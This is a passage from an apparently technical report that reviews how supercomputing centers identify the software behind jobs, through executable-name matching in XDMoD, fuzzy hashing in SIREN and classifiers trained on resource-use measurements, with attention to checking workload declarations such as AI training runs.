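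Timing explains some of this, because the XSEDE tool that made it easy for gateways to attach a name has records only from March 2015 onward, and earlier jobs pull the shares down. But a gateway called SciGaP, which ran its first job in June 2015, after the tool was available, named the person behind only 27 of its 50,770 jobs, while a social science gateway at the University of California, Irvine, did so for 98% of its jobs. The difference seems to have depended mostly on whether each gateway's staff set up the reporting.

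Gateways used only about 3% of XD service units, so they had little effect on any count of computing time. They had a much larger effect on any count of users, because by 2015 more active users came through gateways than used the machines directly. Even where gateway users are named, an identifier is unique only within one gateway, and the same person may appear in several.

### Recent figures and GPU machines

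These coverage figures are now at least nine years old, and Lariat, Stampede and Blue Waters belong to an earlier generation of systems. A limited search of the research literature found no system-wide coverage share for 2024 to 2026, for GPU or other machines. The search did not include individual centers' reports, which may contain one. Any new count of jobs would also be hard to compare with Stampede's 2014 count, because XALT can now skip most short runs.

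The SIREN trial on LUMI, from December 2024 to March 2025, is recent, but it covered only 12 volunteers on a system with about 200 active users a month, so it cannot show how much of LUMI's computing such records would cover. It does show that a job can count as covered when its record reveals very little. One volunteer ran 11,782 jobs, or 88% of the total, and Jakobsche and colleagues recorded only system commands for them. These jobs may have only managed files, or they may have run a static program or a container that SIREN could not see. Because the records don't show which, a useful measure of coverage would have to count only jobs with a record of their main program.

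Detailed monitoring of GPUs can leave out the software, as it did on Princeton's cluster. Sheinberg and colleagues measured 319 GPUs every tenth of a second and analyzed ten days of data, covering 7,399 jobs. They found that half of the jobs kept the GPU's processing units less than 5% busy on average. To describe what the cluster was used for, they sorted jobs by academic department, which they inferred from each user's group. Chemistry reserved 38.2% of the GPU time and computer science 4.9%, but these shares do not show how much of the time went to training neural networks, because a chemist might be training one or running a conventional simulation.

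XALT normally leaves no record of a small run that the scheduler stops at its time limit, and the same data suggest that this gap could matter more on GPU machines than it did on older ones. At Princeton, 34.2% of jobs were stopped at their time limit, compared with about 8% on Stampede, and 95% of the Princeton jobs requested a single GPU. On a similar cluster, XALT could therefore miss the main program in up to a third of jobs. Sheinberg and colleagues note that some users let their jobs reach the time limit on purpose, because their programs save progress regularly and can continue in a new job. Long neural network training runs often work this way, so XALT might miss some of the jobs that are most important to find in a check on AI training.

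## How an executable is matched to an application name

Before the chemist's job can count as NAMD in a usage report, someone or something has to turn the recorded path, such as /home/chemist/bin/namd2, into an application name. XDMoD does this by comparing the path with a list of known applications. Simakov and colleagues describe the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. If Lariat or XALT has a record of the job, take the path of the job's main parallel program.
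2. If not, take the list of processes that tacc_stats saw on the job's nodes and count the process IDs under each name. Linux gives every running process its own ID, so a program that runs as 96 processes has 96 of them. Start with the name that has the most IDs and work down to the first one that is not on a list of common commands to ignore, such as "cp" and "bash".
3. If tacc_stats has no data either, label the job NA and stop.
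4. Compare the path or process name with the reference list, which identifies each application by regular expressions (search patterns that can allow for variations in a name). If a pattern fits, give the job that application's name.
5. If no pattern fits, label the job uncategorized.

The second step usually finds the right program, because a parallel simulation runs many processes, while the commands that copy its files run only a few. It can fail when the main program uses threads instead of multiple processes. A simulation that runs as one process with 16 threads has a single ID, so a helper program with eight processes would outrank it unless the helper was on the ignore list. A job also gets only one application name, even if its script runs two applications in turn.

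The reference list grew from 121 applications in the 2015 study by Gallo and colleagues to 188 in the 2018 report by Simakov and colleagues. Most are widely used open-source packages. A few categories cover things other than scientific applications, such as debugging tools and the commands that open an interactive session. Because the list grows, a program that was uncategorized in one report may be named in the next, and a rise in named jobs may reflect a longer list rather than a change in what people run.

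Three invented paths show what the labels tell a center:

| Recorded path | XDMoD's label | What the center learns |
|---|---|---|
| /home/chemist/bin/namd2 | NAMD | The file has NAMD's usual name |
| /scratch/chemist/run7/a.out | uncategorized | A program ran, but its name matches nothing on the list |
| /usr/bin/python3 | Python | The Python interpreter ran some script |

All three jobs could be protein simulations. Many compilers name their output "a.out" unless the user chooses a name, so the second file could be a copy of NAMD or a twenty-line test program.

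### Where the matching goes wrong

When an executable has a generic name, the center can't tell what the program is or safely group jobs by file name. Jakobsche and colleagues point out that users who reuse the same compilation command can produce many files called "a.out" that belong to different applications.

One application can also run under several executable names. Hadri and colleagues found it challenging to compile a complete list of executables for the packages on their machines. Quantum Espresso, a materials-science package, includes "pw.x", "ph.x" and other separate programs. Among molecular dynamics packages, Amber may run as "pmemd" or "sander", and GROMACS runs as "mdrun". Whoever maintains the list has to know these names, and if one is missing, every run of that program is uncategorized.

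Two applications can also share a name. Hadri and colleagues rank "espresso" among the most used applications on all three of their machines. Their text refers to Quantum Espresso, but the paper they cite for it describes ESPResSo, a different package that simulates soft matter. The mix-up is probably only in the citation, since the executables "pw.x" and "ph.x" belong to Quantum Espresso. But a case-insensitive pattern that matched "espresso" anywhere in a path would confuse the two packages.

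Narrower patterns produce fewer false matches but miss more genuine ones. LAMMPS, a program for simulating materials, usually runs as "lmp". A pattern that matches "lmp" anywhere in a name would count a hypothetical video tool called "filmpost" as LAMMPS, while one that requires exactly "lmp" would miss a copy that a user had renamed "lmp_gpu".

Sometimes a label correctly identifies the software an application is built on, but not the application itself. XDMoD counted some jobs as Charm++, the programming system on which NAMD is built, and Simakov and colleagues say that much of this computing should have been credited to NAMD and other applications. NAMD still came first in their ranking, but its true total was probably higher.

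The mix of programs labeled Charm++ may also have affected the memory figures. Of the ten most used applications on Stampede, only Charm++ showed a trend in memory use per core, which was higher in 2013 than in the following years. Simakov and colleagues do not explain this, but the mix may have changed.

The Python label is even less informative. Many users can share one copy of the interpreter, so the full path may reveal nothing about an individual job either. Identifying the work requires other evidence, such as the packages the script loads.

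XDMoD's published figures also omit some application names that the system recognizes. Simakov and colleagues masked proprietary applications because many of their licenses discourage performance comparisons. One such application, an oil and gas simulation run by ExxonMobil engineers, used 716,800 of Blue Waters' processor cores, according to the technology news site The Next Platform. A funder may accept a label like "INDUSTRY" for such a run, but an inspector checking a workload declaration would need to know more.

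### Do users choose descriptive names?

People who run or study these systems disagree about how well file names identify applications. Robinson and Stringfellow write that, in the Swiss center's experience, users choose sensible, descriptive names in the vast majority of cases. Users also tend to keep the default names of third-party programs, such as "namd2", "cp2k.popt" and "cpmd.x". Robinson and Stringfellow concluded that executable names and launch commands give a very reasonable picture of application use.

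In *Taxonomist*, a paper on identifying programs by their resource use, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues write that looking at names is not useful because users tend to choose non-descriptive ones, such as "submit128.sh", "a.out" and "app_runner.sh". Jakobsche and colleagues also call job names and file names unreliable.

Neither side supports its general claim with a count. Ates and colleagues state theirs in an introduction, without a figure or a citation. They later used records of 58,366 ordinary jobs by 28 people on a 52-node machine, but those jobs had no application labels that could be used to test the claim. Two of their three examples are shell scripts, and a launcher's record normally shows the program that a script starts, unless the user gives the launcher a script to run.

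The best available count comes from SIREN's trial on LUMI, and it supports the Swiss view. The 12 volunteers started 9,042 processes from executables in their own directories. Jakobsche and colleagues used patterns in file names and paths to assign a software label to 99.8% of these processes, all but 17.

That figure overstates how much the names revealed. More than half of the processes, 5,018, were labeled "miniconda", a package for installing Python and other software. The label does not show what those processes were computing. Of the other 4,024, though, only 17 could not be identified from their names and paths. The volunteers had also agreed to the tracking, and with so few users, analysts can tailor their patterns to the files they find. A center with thousands of users has to rely on a general list.

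The jobs that XDMoD could not name provide a second piece of evidence. Simakov and colleagues cite a machine-learning study in which Gallo and colleagues estimated that 80–90% of uncategorized jobs were custom code and only 10–20% were community applications that the patterns had missed. For Stampede in 2014, that would mean the patterns missed roughly 24,000 to 48,000 community-application jobs, compared with the nearly 970,000 they named. If both the estimate and the existing names are right, name matching found at least 95% of the community-application jobs that had a record.

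The two views are therefore largely compatible. The Swiss center's experience fits downloaded programs such as NAMD, which researchers have little reason to rename and which many others run under the same file name. The warnings about unreliable names apply mostly to programs that researchers write themselves, whose names need to make sense only to the people who will run them.

Local staff can also recognize the name of a custom program that is missing from an outsider's list. Four users of Rosa launched a program called Siba 37,443 times in nine months. The name stands for "Simulate Bone Atrophy", and the Swiss staff knew what it was. A national list of widely used packages might well not include it, and XDMoD would then label these jobs uncategorized.

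### A few codes use most of the computing time

Name matching works better for computing time than for the number of programs because a few applications do much of the computing. Austin, Bhimji and colleagues (2015), in *2014 NERSC Workload Analysis*, ranked the codes on the center's Hopper and Edison machines by the hours they used in 2014:

| Codes, from most to least used | Share of hours |
|---|---|
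| Top 13 | 50% |
| Top 25 | 66% |
| Top 50 | 80% |
| Remaining codes (over 600) | 20% |

A list of the 50 most-used codes would cover four-fifths of the computing. The top 13 used an average of 3.8% of the hours each. Covering the last fifth would take more than 600 additional codes, which averaged about 0.03% each.

Usage on Blue Waters was concentrated in fewer applications. According to Jones and colleagues, NAMD used about 18% of the node-hours, and the top five applications used about half. Two of those five, CHROMA and MILC, simulate quarks, and each was used largely by a single project, so staff could confirm the name of such a program by asking one research team. Many of the names XDMoD did not recognize on Blue Waters were specific to individual users and varied widely, as one would expect of custom code.

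Concentration also means that failing to identify a single program can leave a large share of computing time without an application name. On Kraken in 2011, a cosmology code called p-gadget used 72 million processor-hours, close to 10% of the year's total, in 332 runs, while NAMD used 55 million hours in 368,349 runs. If the cosmologists had called their program "a.out", nearly a tenth of the machine's computing time would have had no application name, but the share of unnamed runs would hardly have changed. A high share of named jobs is therefore weak evidence that any one very large computation, such as the training of an advanced AI model, has been identified.

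The concentration figures depend on how codes are named. The chart by Austin and colleagues lists "sextet.x" and "python-mpi" among the largest codes, and both look more like file names than application names. Computing was less concentrated than the chart shows if "python-mpi" covers many different scripts, and more concentrated if some of the 600 smaller codes are renamed copies of larger ones.

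These measurements also predate the rise in Python jobs on GPUs that White and colleagues reported in 2024. As more work moves to Python, a larger share of computing time could be recorded under one uninformative name.

### What a matching name proves

A match between the filename "namd2" and the application NAMD shows only what the file is called. A user can rename the file with one command without changing what the program does. Jakobsche and colleagues say their own labels likewise do not establish what the software is about.

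A name can also cover many versions of a program. One volunteer in the LUMI trial ran 625 processes labeled "icon", a name that the researchers link to climate and weather simulation. The executables had 175 different fuzzy hashes, so they were not all the same file. The differences could come from compiler settings, software versions or changes to the code. They hardly matter for counting how often people use ICON, but a declaration that specified a particular version would need more than the name.

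The name is better evidence when the file is in a directory where the center's staff install software, because the staff built the program themselves. The share of launches that use these copies varies greatly. From the figures that Hadri and colleagues give for Kraken, staff-installed copies accounted for at least 87% of NAMD launches. On Jaguar, 97% of LAMMPS launches used copies that users had installed. Some users also copy a staff-installed program to their own storage before running it, so its origin can't be determined from the path alone. Hadri and colleagues recommend using ALTD's tag to identify such copies.

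No published study appears to have checked a sample of matched names against the programs' source code. The closest substitutes are the machine-learning estimate for uncategorized jobs and the similarity search in the SIREN trial, which matched the 17 unlabeled processes to files already labeled "icon". Both try to identify programs that have no name, so they don't measure how often a program with a recognized name is really something else.

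A center could carry out an audit of that kind if it keeps copies of executables or can ask users for them. Staff could draw a random sample of jobs labeled NAMD, obtain the source code and build instructions for each executable, and check whether they produce a matching program. They would need to sample the largest jobs separately, because a few hundred of those can use as much computing as hundreds of thousands of small ones.

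## Identifying a program from its file, libraries and packages

A center can compare the contents of a program file with those of programs it already knows, instead of relying on the file's name. XALT and SIREN both compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the contents, so staff can compare these strings without copying the file.

### Exact matches

XALT uses SHA-1, a cryptographic hash that depends only on a file's contents, not its name. Even slightly different contents produce unrelated hashes. According to *Contextual hashing*, a set of lecture notes from UMass Amherst, changing a single bit of the input changes about half the bits of a cryptographic hash.

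If the chemist copies namd2 and renames the copy, the two hashes match. This is much stronger evidence than a matching name, because nobody can practically build a different program with the same hash. But if the chemist rebuilds namd2 with a newer compiler, the hash changes completely. The center can then tell that the file is different, but not whether it is still NAMD.

Exact matching still covers many jobs. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, point out that users often change a program's input data without changing the program. In the LUMI trial, two volunteers ran 2,104 GROMACS processes, apparently all from identical copies of one file, so a center could have labeled every run after identifying that file once. The trial's icon processes came from many different files, and a center relying on exact matches would have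 had to identify each file separately.

### How SSDeep compares similar files

SIREN computes its fuzzy hashes with SSDeep, a tool based on a method that Kornblum (2006) introduced for computer forensics. SSDeep splits a file into chunks, reduces each chunk to one character, and joins the characters into a string.

SSDeep moves a seven-byte window through the file and ends a chunk wherever those seven bytes meet a numerical condition. An extra byte usually changes only the chunk that contains it, because the later boundaries move with the bytes around them. If every chunk had a fixed length, an extra byte near the start would shift everything after it and change every later chunk.

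As a simplified example, suppose that a program file were readable text and that a chunk ended at every semicolon. Two versions of an invented program might produce these characters:

| Old version | Character | New version | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| read atoms; | K | read atoms; | K |
| find forces; | r | find all forces; | m |
| move atoms; | 7 | move atoms; | 7 |
| (no such step) | | check energy; | x |
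| save frame; | Q | save frame; | Q |

The old file's hash is "Kr7Q" and the new file's is "Km7xQ". Turning the first into the second takes two edits, replacing "r" with "m" and inserting "x". SSDeep counts insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighboring characters, then converts the result into a score from 0 (no similarity) to 100 (effectively identical).

Jakobsche and Ciorba compared versions 43.1 and 46.0 of OpenMalaria, which had been compiled with different toolchains. They hashed the symbol names, the names of functions and variables stored in each executable. The two hashes share an unbroken run of 33 characters, and SSDeep gave them a similarity score of 79.

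An SSDeep string has at most 64 characters, so each character of a 10-megabyte program's hash represents more than 150 kilobytes. Small changes scattered through the file can alter most of the string. In *Bytewise approximate matching*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025) call the string's short length SSDeep's main weakness.

Someone also has to decide what score counts as a match. *Classifying jobs and predicting applications in HPC systems* (Narayanan, 2022), a student project at Basel, grouped NASA benchmark programs by the readable text inside their executables. A threshold of 55 put several programs in one group, while 90 split one program into several groups. A threshold of 85 worked best, but Narayanan chose it by inspecting the same files, so it may not suit other software.

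### A classifier for installed programs

Jakobsche and Ciorba replaced the hand-picked threshold with machine learning. They collected 5,333 executables installed on sciCORE, the University of Basel's cluster. Folders there are organized by program and version, so they used the top folder's name as the label. They kept only programs with at least three versions and only files that still contained their symbol names, which left 92 programs. Some "versions" were only new builds of the same release, such as the three copies of Velvet 1.2.10, a program that assembles DNA sequences.

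A center will always come across programs that are not in its reference collection, and it should label these "unknown". To test this, the researchers kept 19 programs, with 852 files, out of the training data. They used 2,688 files from the other 73 programs for training and 1,793 for testing. For each file, they computed SSDeep scores for the raw contents, the readable text and the symbol names. They gave these scores to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. When the model's confidence in its top prediction fell below a set threshold, it labeled the file unknown.

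The classifier labeled 89% of the 2,645 test files correctly, but performance varied a lot between programs, as the selected rows show. Precision is the share of files given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of files belonging under a label that received it.

| Correct label | Test files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (19 withheld programs) | 852 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
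| kentUtils | 352 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FSL | 351 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BigDFT | 28 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| MUMmer | 26 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Augustus | 10 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

FSL and kentUtils raise the overall accuracy because they supplied more than a quarter of the test files and the classifier labeled almost all of them correctly. Without them, accuracy would have been about 85%. Jakobsche and Ciorba also report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.90 with every program weighted equally. Programs with few test files affect this average, since 11 of the 73 known programs had only one test file each, all correctly labeled.

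The recall of 0.75 for unknown programs matters most to anyone looking for undeclared software. At that recall, the classifier gave about 213 of the 852 withheld files the name of a known program. It labeled only about 3% of the files from known programs as unknown. Jakobsche and Ciorba note that a center could catch more unknown programs by raising the confidence threshold, but it would also get more false alarms.

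Some of these errors arose because one program had two labels. A gene-finding program sat in two folders, "Augustus" and "AUGUSTUS", and the random split treated the first as known and the second as unknown. The classifier often labeled AUGUSTUS files "Augustus", which was correct but counted as an error. "CellRanger" and "Cell-Ranger" were also one program. But the Augustus mix-up explains few of the missed unknowns. Judging by the precision figure, the classifier was marked wrong for using the label "Augustus" about 14 times, which leaves roughly 200 of the 213 errors unexplained.

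Symbol names were the most useful evidence, accounting for 79% of the model's measured feature importance, compared with 14% for readable text and 7% for the raw file. Jakobsche and Ciorba explain that function names usually stay the same between versions, while a new compiler or a small correction to the code changes the raw file.

The study tested the classifier only on software already installed on the cluster, not on files that users had built. It should work fairly well on a user's own build of a program that the center already has. It is less useful for custom code, because the center has no labeled copy to compare it with, and Gallo and colleagues estimated that such code accounts for most of XDMoD's uncategorized jobs. The best possible label for these programs is "unknown", although a center could still use the hashes to check whether a research group is running the same code as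 last month.

### SIREN's unknown program

SIREN applied the same three fuzzy hashes to programs that people were using on LUMI. Jakobsche and colleagues report a total of 2,317,859 processes for this trial, but their breakdown by user shows that this figure covers only programs in system directories. Another 9,042 processes ran from users' own directories, and 23,316 ran a centrally installed copy of Python, which brings the total to 2,350,217. Only the 9,042 processes from users' directories, about 0.4% of the total, have fuzzy hashes of their executables.

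The 17 processes that file names and paths could not identify all belonged to one volunteer, who ran them in three jobs from seven different files. Jakobsche and colleagues compared the unknown program with the labeled ones on six measures. The raw file, readable text and symbol names describe the program file itself. The other three are fuzzy hashes of lists: the modules loaded in the user's session, the compilers that left a trace in the file, and the shared libraries that the program loaded. All ten of the closest matches carried the label "icon", the name of a climate model:

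| Closest matches | Average | Modules | Compilers | Libraries | Raw file | Readable text | Symbol names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 94.8 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
| 3rd | 83.7 | 94 | 100 | 57 | 68 | 83 | 100 |
| 4th | 81.3 | 82 | 100 | 57 | 69 | 80 | 100 |
| 5th and 6th | 77.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 85 | 82 |
| 7th and 8th | 74.8 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 82 |
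| 9th and 10th | 67.0 | 94 | 100 | 57 | 0 | 69 | 82 |

The first match scored 100 on every measure, so the unknown file was almost certainly a copy of a known one under another name. An ordinary cryptographic hash would probably have found it too. Fuzzy hashing was more useful for the last six matches. Their raw-file score was 0, so a comparison of whole files would have missed them, but their symbol names still scored 82.

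The averages make the weaker matches look better than they are. Every match scored 100 for compilers, a score that any two programs built with the same compilers could get. The average for the last two matches would fall from 67 to about 50 if it included only the three measures of the program file.

Most of the labeled files were also icon (175 of 194 distinct files, or 90%, by the counts Jakobsche and colleagues report), so a search for similar files was likely to rank icon files near the top. The researchers do not give the score of the closest program other than icon. Without that score, readers cannot tell how clearly SIREN separated icon from other software, or what threshold a center should use.

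Even the perfect match connects the unknown file only to another file that someone had named "icon". Jakobsche and colleagues look for further support in the program's libraries. They do not report any check against icon's source code, and they had only one unknown program to test.

### Why raw-file scores are unreliable

Independent tests suggest that the zeros in SIREN's raw-file column are typical. Jakobs and colleagues compared program files that had the same name and path in different releases of Windows and Linux, and SSDeep gave most pairs a score of 0. But it did find groups of similar versions among neighboring releases of Firefox and other desktop programs.

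Other fuzzy hashes may work better. In the same tests, TLSH, which counts short byte sequences throughout a file, was the only one of four methods to detect similarity across operating system releases effectively. According to Jakobs and colleagues, *Beyond precision and recall* (Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti, 2018) also found SSDeep weak at most tasks. TLSH was better at recognizing a program after changes to its source code, and a third method, sdhash, was better after a change of compiler. But TLSH can give two unrelated files a score above 30 just because they are similar in size, so a center would need a high threshold.

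Static linking can make these methods report false matches or miss real ones. Jakobs and colleagues found that an ordinary Linux program called ipp-usb matched several pieces of malware because all of them were written in Go, a language whose compiler copies a large body of shared code into each program. In another case, one member of a malware family matched none of the others because a copy of the OpenSSL security library made up much of its file. The tests used raw files, so they do not show how well SSDeep works on symbol names. Shared code could affect those too, since a statically linked library adds its own function names.

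### What loaded libraries reveal

A program's libraries can narrow down what it is for. The icon files on LUMI loaded Fortran libraries, as well as HDF5 and NetCDF, which store large scientific datasets. They also loaded a library called "climatedt", from a European project to build a detailed digital model of the climate. Only climatedt points specifically to climate work. Other programs loaded libraries for AMD's GPUs, which shows what hardware they were built for but not what problem they were solving.

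More general libraries may not even distinguish one program from another. When Narayanan compared the library lists of the NASA benchmarks, SSDeep put 45 executables of different programs into a single group. Two builds of the benchmark "bt" had a similarity score of 61, while a build of a different benchmark, "cg", scored 69 against one of the "bt" builds. Part of the problem was that the command used to list the libraries also prints the memory address where each one is loaded, which can change from run to run. Leaving out the addresses would remove this noise, but programs that use the same libraries would still look alike.

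A program can also load a library that it does not need. In the LUMI trial, 54 of the 161,418 processes that ran bash, the standard Linux command interpreter, loaded a mathematics library that bash does not normally use. Jakobsche and colleagues think the cause may have been the user's environment or a calculator called from a script. The lists of loaded libraries also included SIREN's own library for every labeled program, because SIREN had added it.

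The libraries a program loads are better evidence of the tools available to it than of its task. For example, a climate model and a script that plots its results may both load NetCDF. The same problem arises with PyTorch in AI workloads, because it can be used to train a neural network or to run one that is already trained. A record that a job loaded PyTorch would support a declaration that the job involved machine learning, but would not show whether it was training or inference.

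### Python packages

Package lists make the label "Python" more informative, but they too can contain general-purpose entries that reveal little about a program. The three LUMI volunteers who used a centrally installed Python all loaded "heapq" and "struct", which come with Python and reveal almost nothing. Some also loaded NumPy, SciPy or pandas, which suggest numerical work or data analysis in almost any field. A package written for one purpose, such as a climate library, would reveal more.

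SIREN probably misses some packages written entirely in Python, because the memory map it reads normally lists compiled code but not plain Python source. The trial's package counts also leave out copies of Python installed in users' own directories, because SIREN treats those as ordinary user programs. Many AI researchers set up Python this way.

The fuzzy hash of the script shows whether users are running the same code again. The three volunteers ran 23,316 Python processes from about 38 distinct scripts. One interpreter accounted for 14,884 of these processes but only six scripts, so staff could have learned what most of the work was by asking one user about those six. They would still have needed to ask, because the hash does not reveal what a script does. A user can also change the task completely by using a different settings file or dataset, without editing the script.

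### Disguised programs and newer methods

Neither Basel's classifier nor SIREN has been tested on users who were trying to hide what they ran. Jakobsche and Ciorba's dataset contained no malicious or illicit software. The LUMI participants were volunteers, and *Application Fingerprinting* (Jakobsche, 2025), an invitation to LUMI users, said that people who mainly ran containers could not join, which probably excluded some AI users.

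These methods depend heavily on information that a user can remove. A standard Linux command can strip the symbol names from an executable without changing what it computes, and the Basel classifier does not work on stripped files. A user could also make a program resemble a declared one by adding misleading names. Malware researchers have more experience with deliberate disguise, and *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) concludes that no similarity-hashing method detects evasion effectively.

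No larger trial of SIREN, and no test of the Basel classifier on users' own programs, appears to have been published in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from *EXHIB* (2026), a benchmark for matching individual functions rather than whole programs. In its tests, FCatalog, a fuzzy-hashing tool that uses no machine learning, rivaled several newer learned methods. *EXHIB* still concludes that fuzzy hashing is a useful baseline but no longer the best available approach.

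For GPU programs, *Penrose* (2025) proposes a fingerprint based on kernels, the routines that run on the GPU. The GPU's driver would compute a cryptographic hash of each kernel's code and record the order in which the kernels run. Similar sequences would indicate the same application. This could distinguish two Python jobs that share an interpreter but run different GPU code. The fingerprints are meant to group runs without revealing the application's name, so a center would still need labeled examples to identify it. Recompiling a kernel could also change its hash, so exact matching could again fail.

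## Identifying a program from its resource use

A program leaves a pattern in measurements of the processor, memory and storage it uses. If the chemist renames namd2 or strips out its symbol names, the simulation still does the same calculations and uses the machine in much the same way. A center that collects these measurements with a tool such as tacc_stats can compare an unidentified job with jobs whose programs it already knows.

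Two measurements are enough to illustrate the idea. One is clock ticks per instruction, the average number of processor cycles that each instruction takes, which rises when a program often has to wait for data. The other is the memory used on each node. Suppose that three programs typically produced these invented values:

| Program | Clock ticks per instruction | Memory per node |
|---|---|---|
| NAMD | 0.7 | 6 GB |
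| VASP | 1.0 | 20 GB |
| WRF (a weather model) | 1.5 | 12 GB |

If a job called "a.out" averages 0.7 ticks per instruction and 7 GB per node, NAMD is the best guess. But one program can produce different values with different input data, and the values for many programs overlap on any two measurements. Researchers therefore use more measurements and train a machine-learning model, called a classifier, to find the combinations that distinguish one program from another.

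### Twenty applications on Stampede

Gallo and colleagues tested this approach on Stampede's jobs from 2014. They used the application names that XDMoD had found by matching file paths as the correct answers. Their main classifier was a support vector machine, which treats each job as a point whose coordinates are its measurements and looks for the boundaries that separate the applications by the widest margin. They trained it on 100,000 jobs and tested it on another 100,000, all from 20 applications. It classified 97% of the test jobs correctly.

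VASP and NAMD raise this figure, because they made up half of the test jobs and the classifier rarely missed them. The counts of correct and incorrect labels give these shares for selected applications:

| Application | Test jobs | Correctly named | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VASP | 32,918 | 98.7% | LAMMPS |
| NAMD | 17,337 | 98.4% | VASP |
| GROMACS | 7,908 | 97.3% | LAMMPS |
| GADGET (cosmology) | 717 | 82.8% | VASP |
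| Python | 868 | 77.3% | VASP |

With every application weighted equally, the average is about 93%. In 1,262 of the 3,314 errors (38%), the classifier mislabeled another program as VASP, the most common application. Gallo and colleagues attribute errors to how common each application is and to similarity between programs. GROMACS and LAMMPS, for example, both simulate the movement of molecules.

The classifier did not need every measurement. Gallo and colleagues also trained a random forest, which reached 97% too, and then removed its least useful measurements step by step. Accuracy stayed at about 90% with only five left:

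- clock ticks per instruction
- clock ticks per load from the processor's fastest cache
- the share of processor time spent in the operating system
- memory used per node
- how much memory use varied between a job's nodes

A different set of five measurements, including disk and network readings, did about as well. The pattern is evidently spread across many measurements, so a center could lose some of them and still identify most of these programs.

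In another test, Gallo and colleagues sorted applications into 12 broad categories, such as molecular dynamics and astrophysics. The classifier again got 97% right overall, but only 65.67% for Python, the lowest share of any category. They attribute the weak results to categories with very few jobs, but that can't fully explain Python's score, because Python had 2,041 jobs while Matlab had 125 and scored 91%. A likelier reason is that "Python" covers many unrelated scripts, which have no common pattern for a classifier to learn.

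All these scores measure agreement with file names, since the names supplied the correct answers. The scores are also indirect evidence that the names are usually right. If many files called "namd2" had contained other programs, the classifier would have struggled to predict the name from the measurements. But if one user had always given the same wrong name to the same program, the classifier could have learned that name as correct.

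### When the program may not be on the list

The 97% is a closed-set accuracy, measured on jobs that all ran programs the classifier had learned. A center's jobs would be an open set, in which some run programs the classifier has never seen. A classifier with no "unknown" option mislabels every one of these jobs as a program it knows. In the invented example above, it would have to label a job with 4 ticks per instruction and 60 GB per node as NAMD, VASP or WRF.

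A classifier can be much less accurate when many jobs run programs outside the set it can name. On Stampede, about 42% of jobs had no application name. If none of them ran one of the 20 applications, a classifier that had to name every job would be right for at most 0.97 × 58%, or about 56%, of all jobs.

Gallo and colleagues handled this much as the Basel researchers later did, by leaving a job unclassified when the probability of the best guess fell below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier still classified more than 85% of the known test jobs.

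The classifier could place a much smaller share of the jobs that XDMoD had been unable to name, about 20% or fewer at a threshold of about 0.8. Stampede had 714,209 uncategorized and NA jobs, so if the classifier placed 20% of them, about 571,000 would remain unnamed. Sorting the jobs into the 12 broad categories helped only slightly.

The classifier worked best on jobs the center could already identify by name. It left at least four-fifths of the others unresolved, which matters more than the 97% figure to a center that wants to know what its unnamed jobs are running.

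### Were the unmatched jobs custom code?

Simakov and colleagues cite the Stampede study for the estimate that 80–90% of uncategorized jobs were custom code, but that paper does not give the figure. It reports how many jobs the classifier could identify and says the uncategorized jobs are mainly custom applications. The 80–90% appears to be the share of jobs that the classifier could not identify.

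A failed match is evidence of custom code, because the classifier would probably have recognized an ordinary run of one of the 20 applications. It placed more than 85% of known jobs even at the stricter threshold. If it did equally well on uncategorized jobs that ran the same applications, such jobs could make up at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24%, of all uncategorized jobs.

This does not prove that the rest were custom code. The classifier was apparently trained on only 20 of the 121 applications on XDMoD's list at the time, so a renamed copy of one of the other 101 could easily have failed to match. The test with broad categories is some evidence against this explanation, since a renamed chemistry package would probably still have resembled other chemistry packages. Even a program the classifier was trained on can behave unusually, for example in a short test run or after a user has modified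 it, and people who rename a program may be more likely than others to test or modify it.

Some of the remaining 10–20% may also be custom code, misidentified because it resembles a community application closely enough to pass the threshold.

Staff could settle the question by asking the owners of a random sample of uncategorized jobs what they had run. Neither paper reports such a survey. Without one, any estimate of the number of community-application jobs that name matching misses depends on an untested assumption. The claim also leaves out the NA jobs, of which there were twice as many. Many of those were probably interactive sessions or single-process jobs, whose resource use would look unusual whatever program they ran.

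### Taxonomist's "unknown" label

Ates and colleagues designed Taxonomist to detect unfamiliar programs. They used Volta, a 52-node Cray machine at Sandia National Laboratories, whose monitoring system recorded 721 measurements on every node every second. Taxonomist cuts 40 seconds from the start and end of each run, when programs are loading or shutting down. It then reduces each measurement to 11 statistics, such as the average, the maximum and several percentiles, which gives almost 8,000 numbers for each node.

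Taxonomist uses a separate classifier for each of 11 benchmark programs, small codes that imitate common types of scientific computing. If no classifier reaches a confidence of 0.75, Taxonomist labels the program running on the node "unknown". For a random forest, confidence is the share of decision trees that agree on the answer.

When the training data included all 11 programs and all their inputs, the average F1 score was 1.00, the highest possible. Ates and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic and report two harder tests. In the first, they left one set of inputs for each program out of the training data, and Taxonomist still recognized the programs in most cases. In the second, they left out whole programs, one at a time, and Taxonomist usually labeled the omitted program unknown. It did worst with BT and SP, two benchmarks that solve similar equations, and tended to confuse them.

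These two tests are more informative than closed-set accuracy, although the researchers chose the 0.75 threshold because it gave the best average score on the same tests. Their trials with several cryptocurrency miners and a password cracker were a more independent check. Taxonomist had not been trained on any of these programs, and it labeled nearly all of the runs unknown.

The researchers also tested Taxonomist on 58,366 ordinary jobs run on Volta over six months. These jobs had no application labels, so the researchers counted "unknown" as the correct answer for all of them. A classifier that labeled everything unknown would have had a perfect score. Taxonomist's near-perfect result therefore shows that it rarely mistook ordinary work for one of its 11 benchmarks, but not that it can identify the applications people actually use.

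The "unknown" label alone would also be a poor alarm, because Taxonomist gave it to both the miners and the scientists' ordinary jobs. Staff at a center where users run a lot of custom code would see it constantly. Ates and colleagues suggest training Taxonomist on whichever applications are of interest, so a center worried about mining could train it on known miners. That would catch only software similar to those miners.

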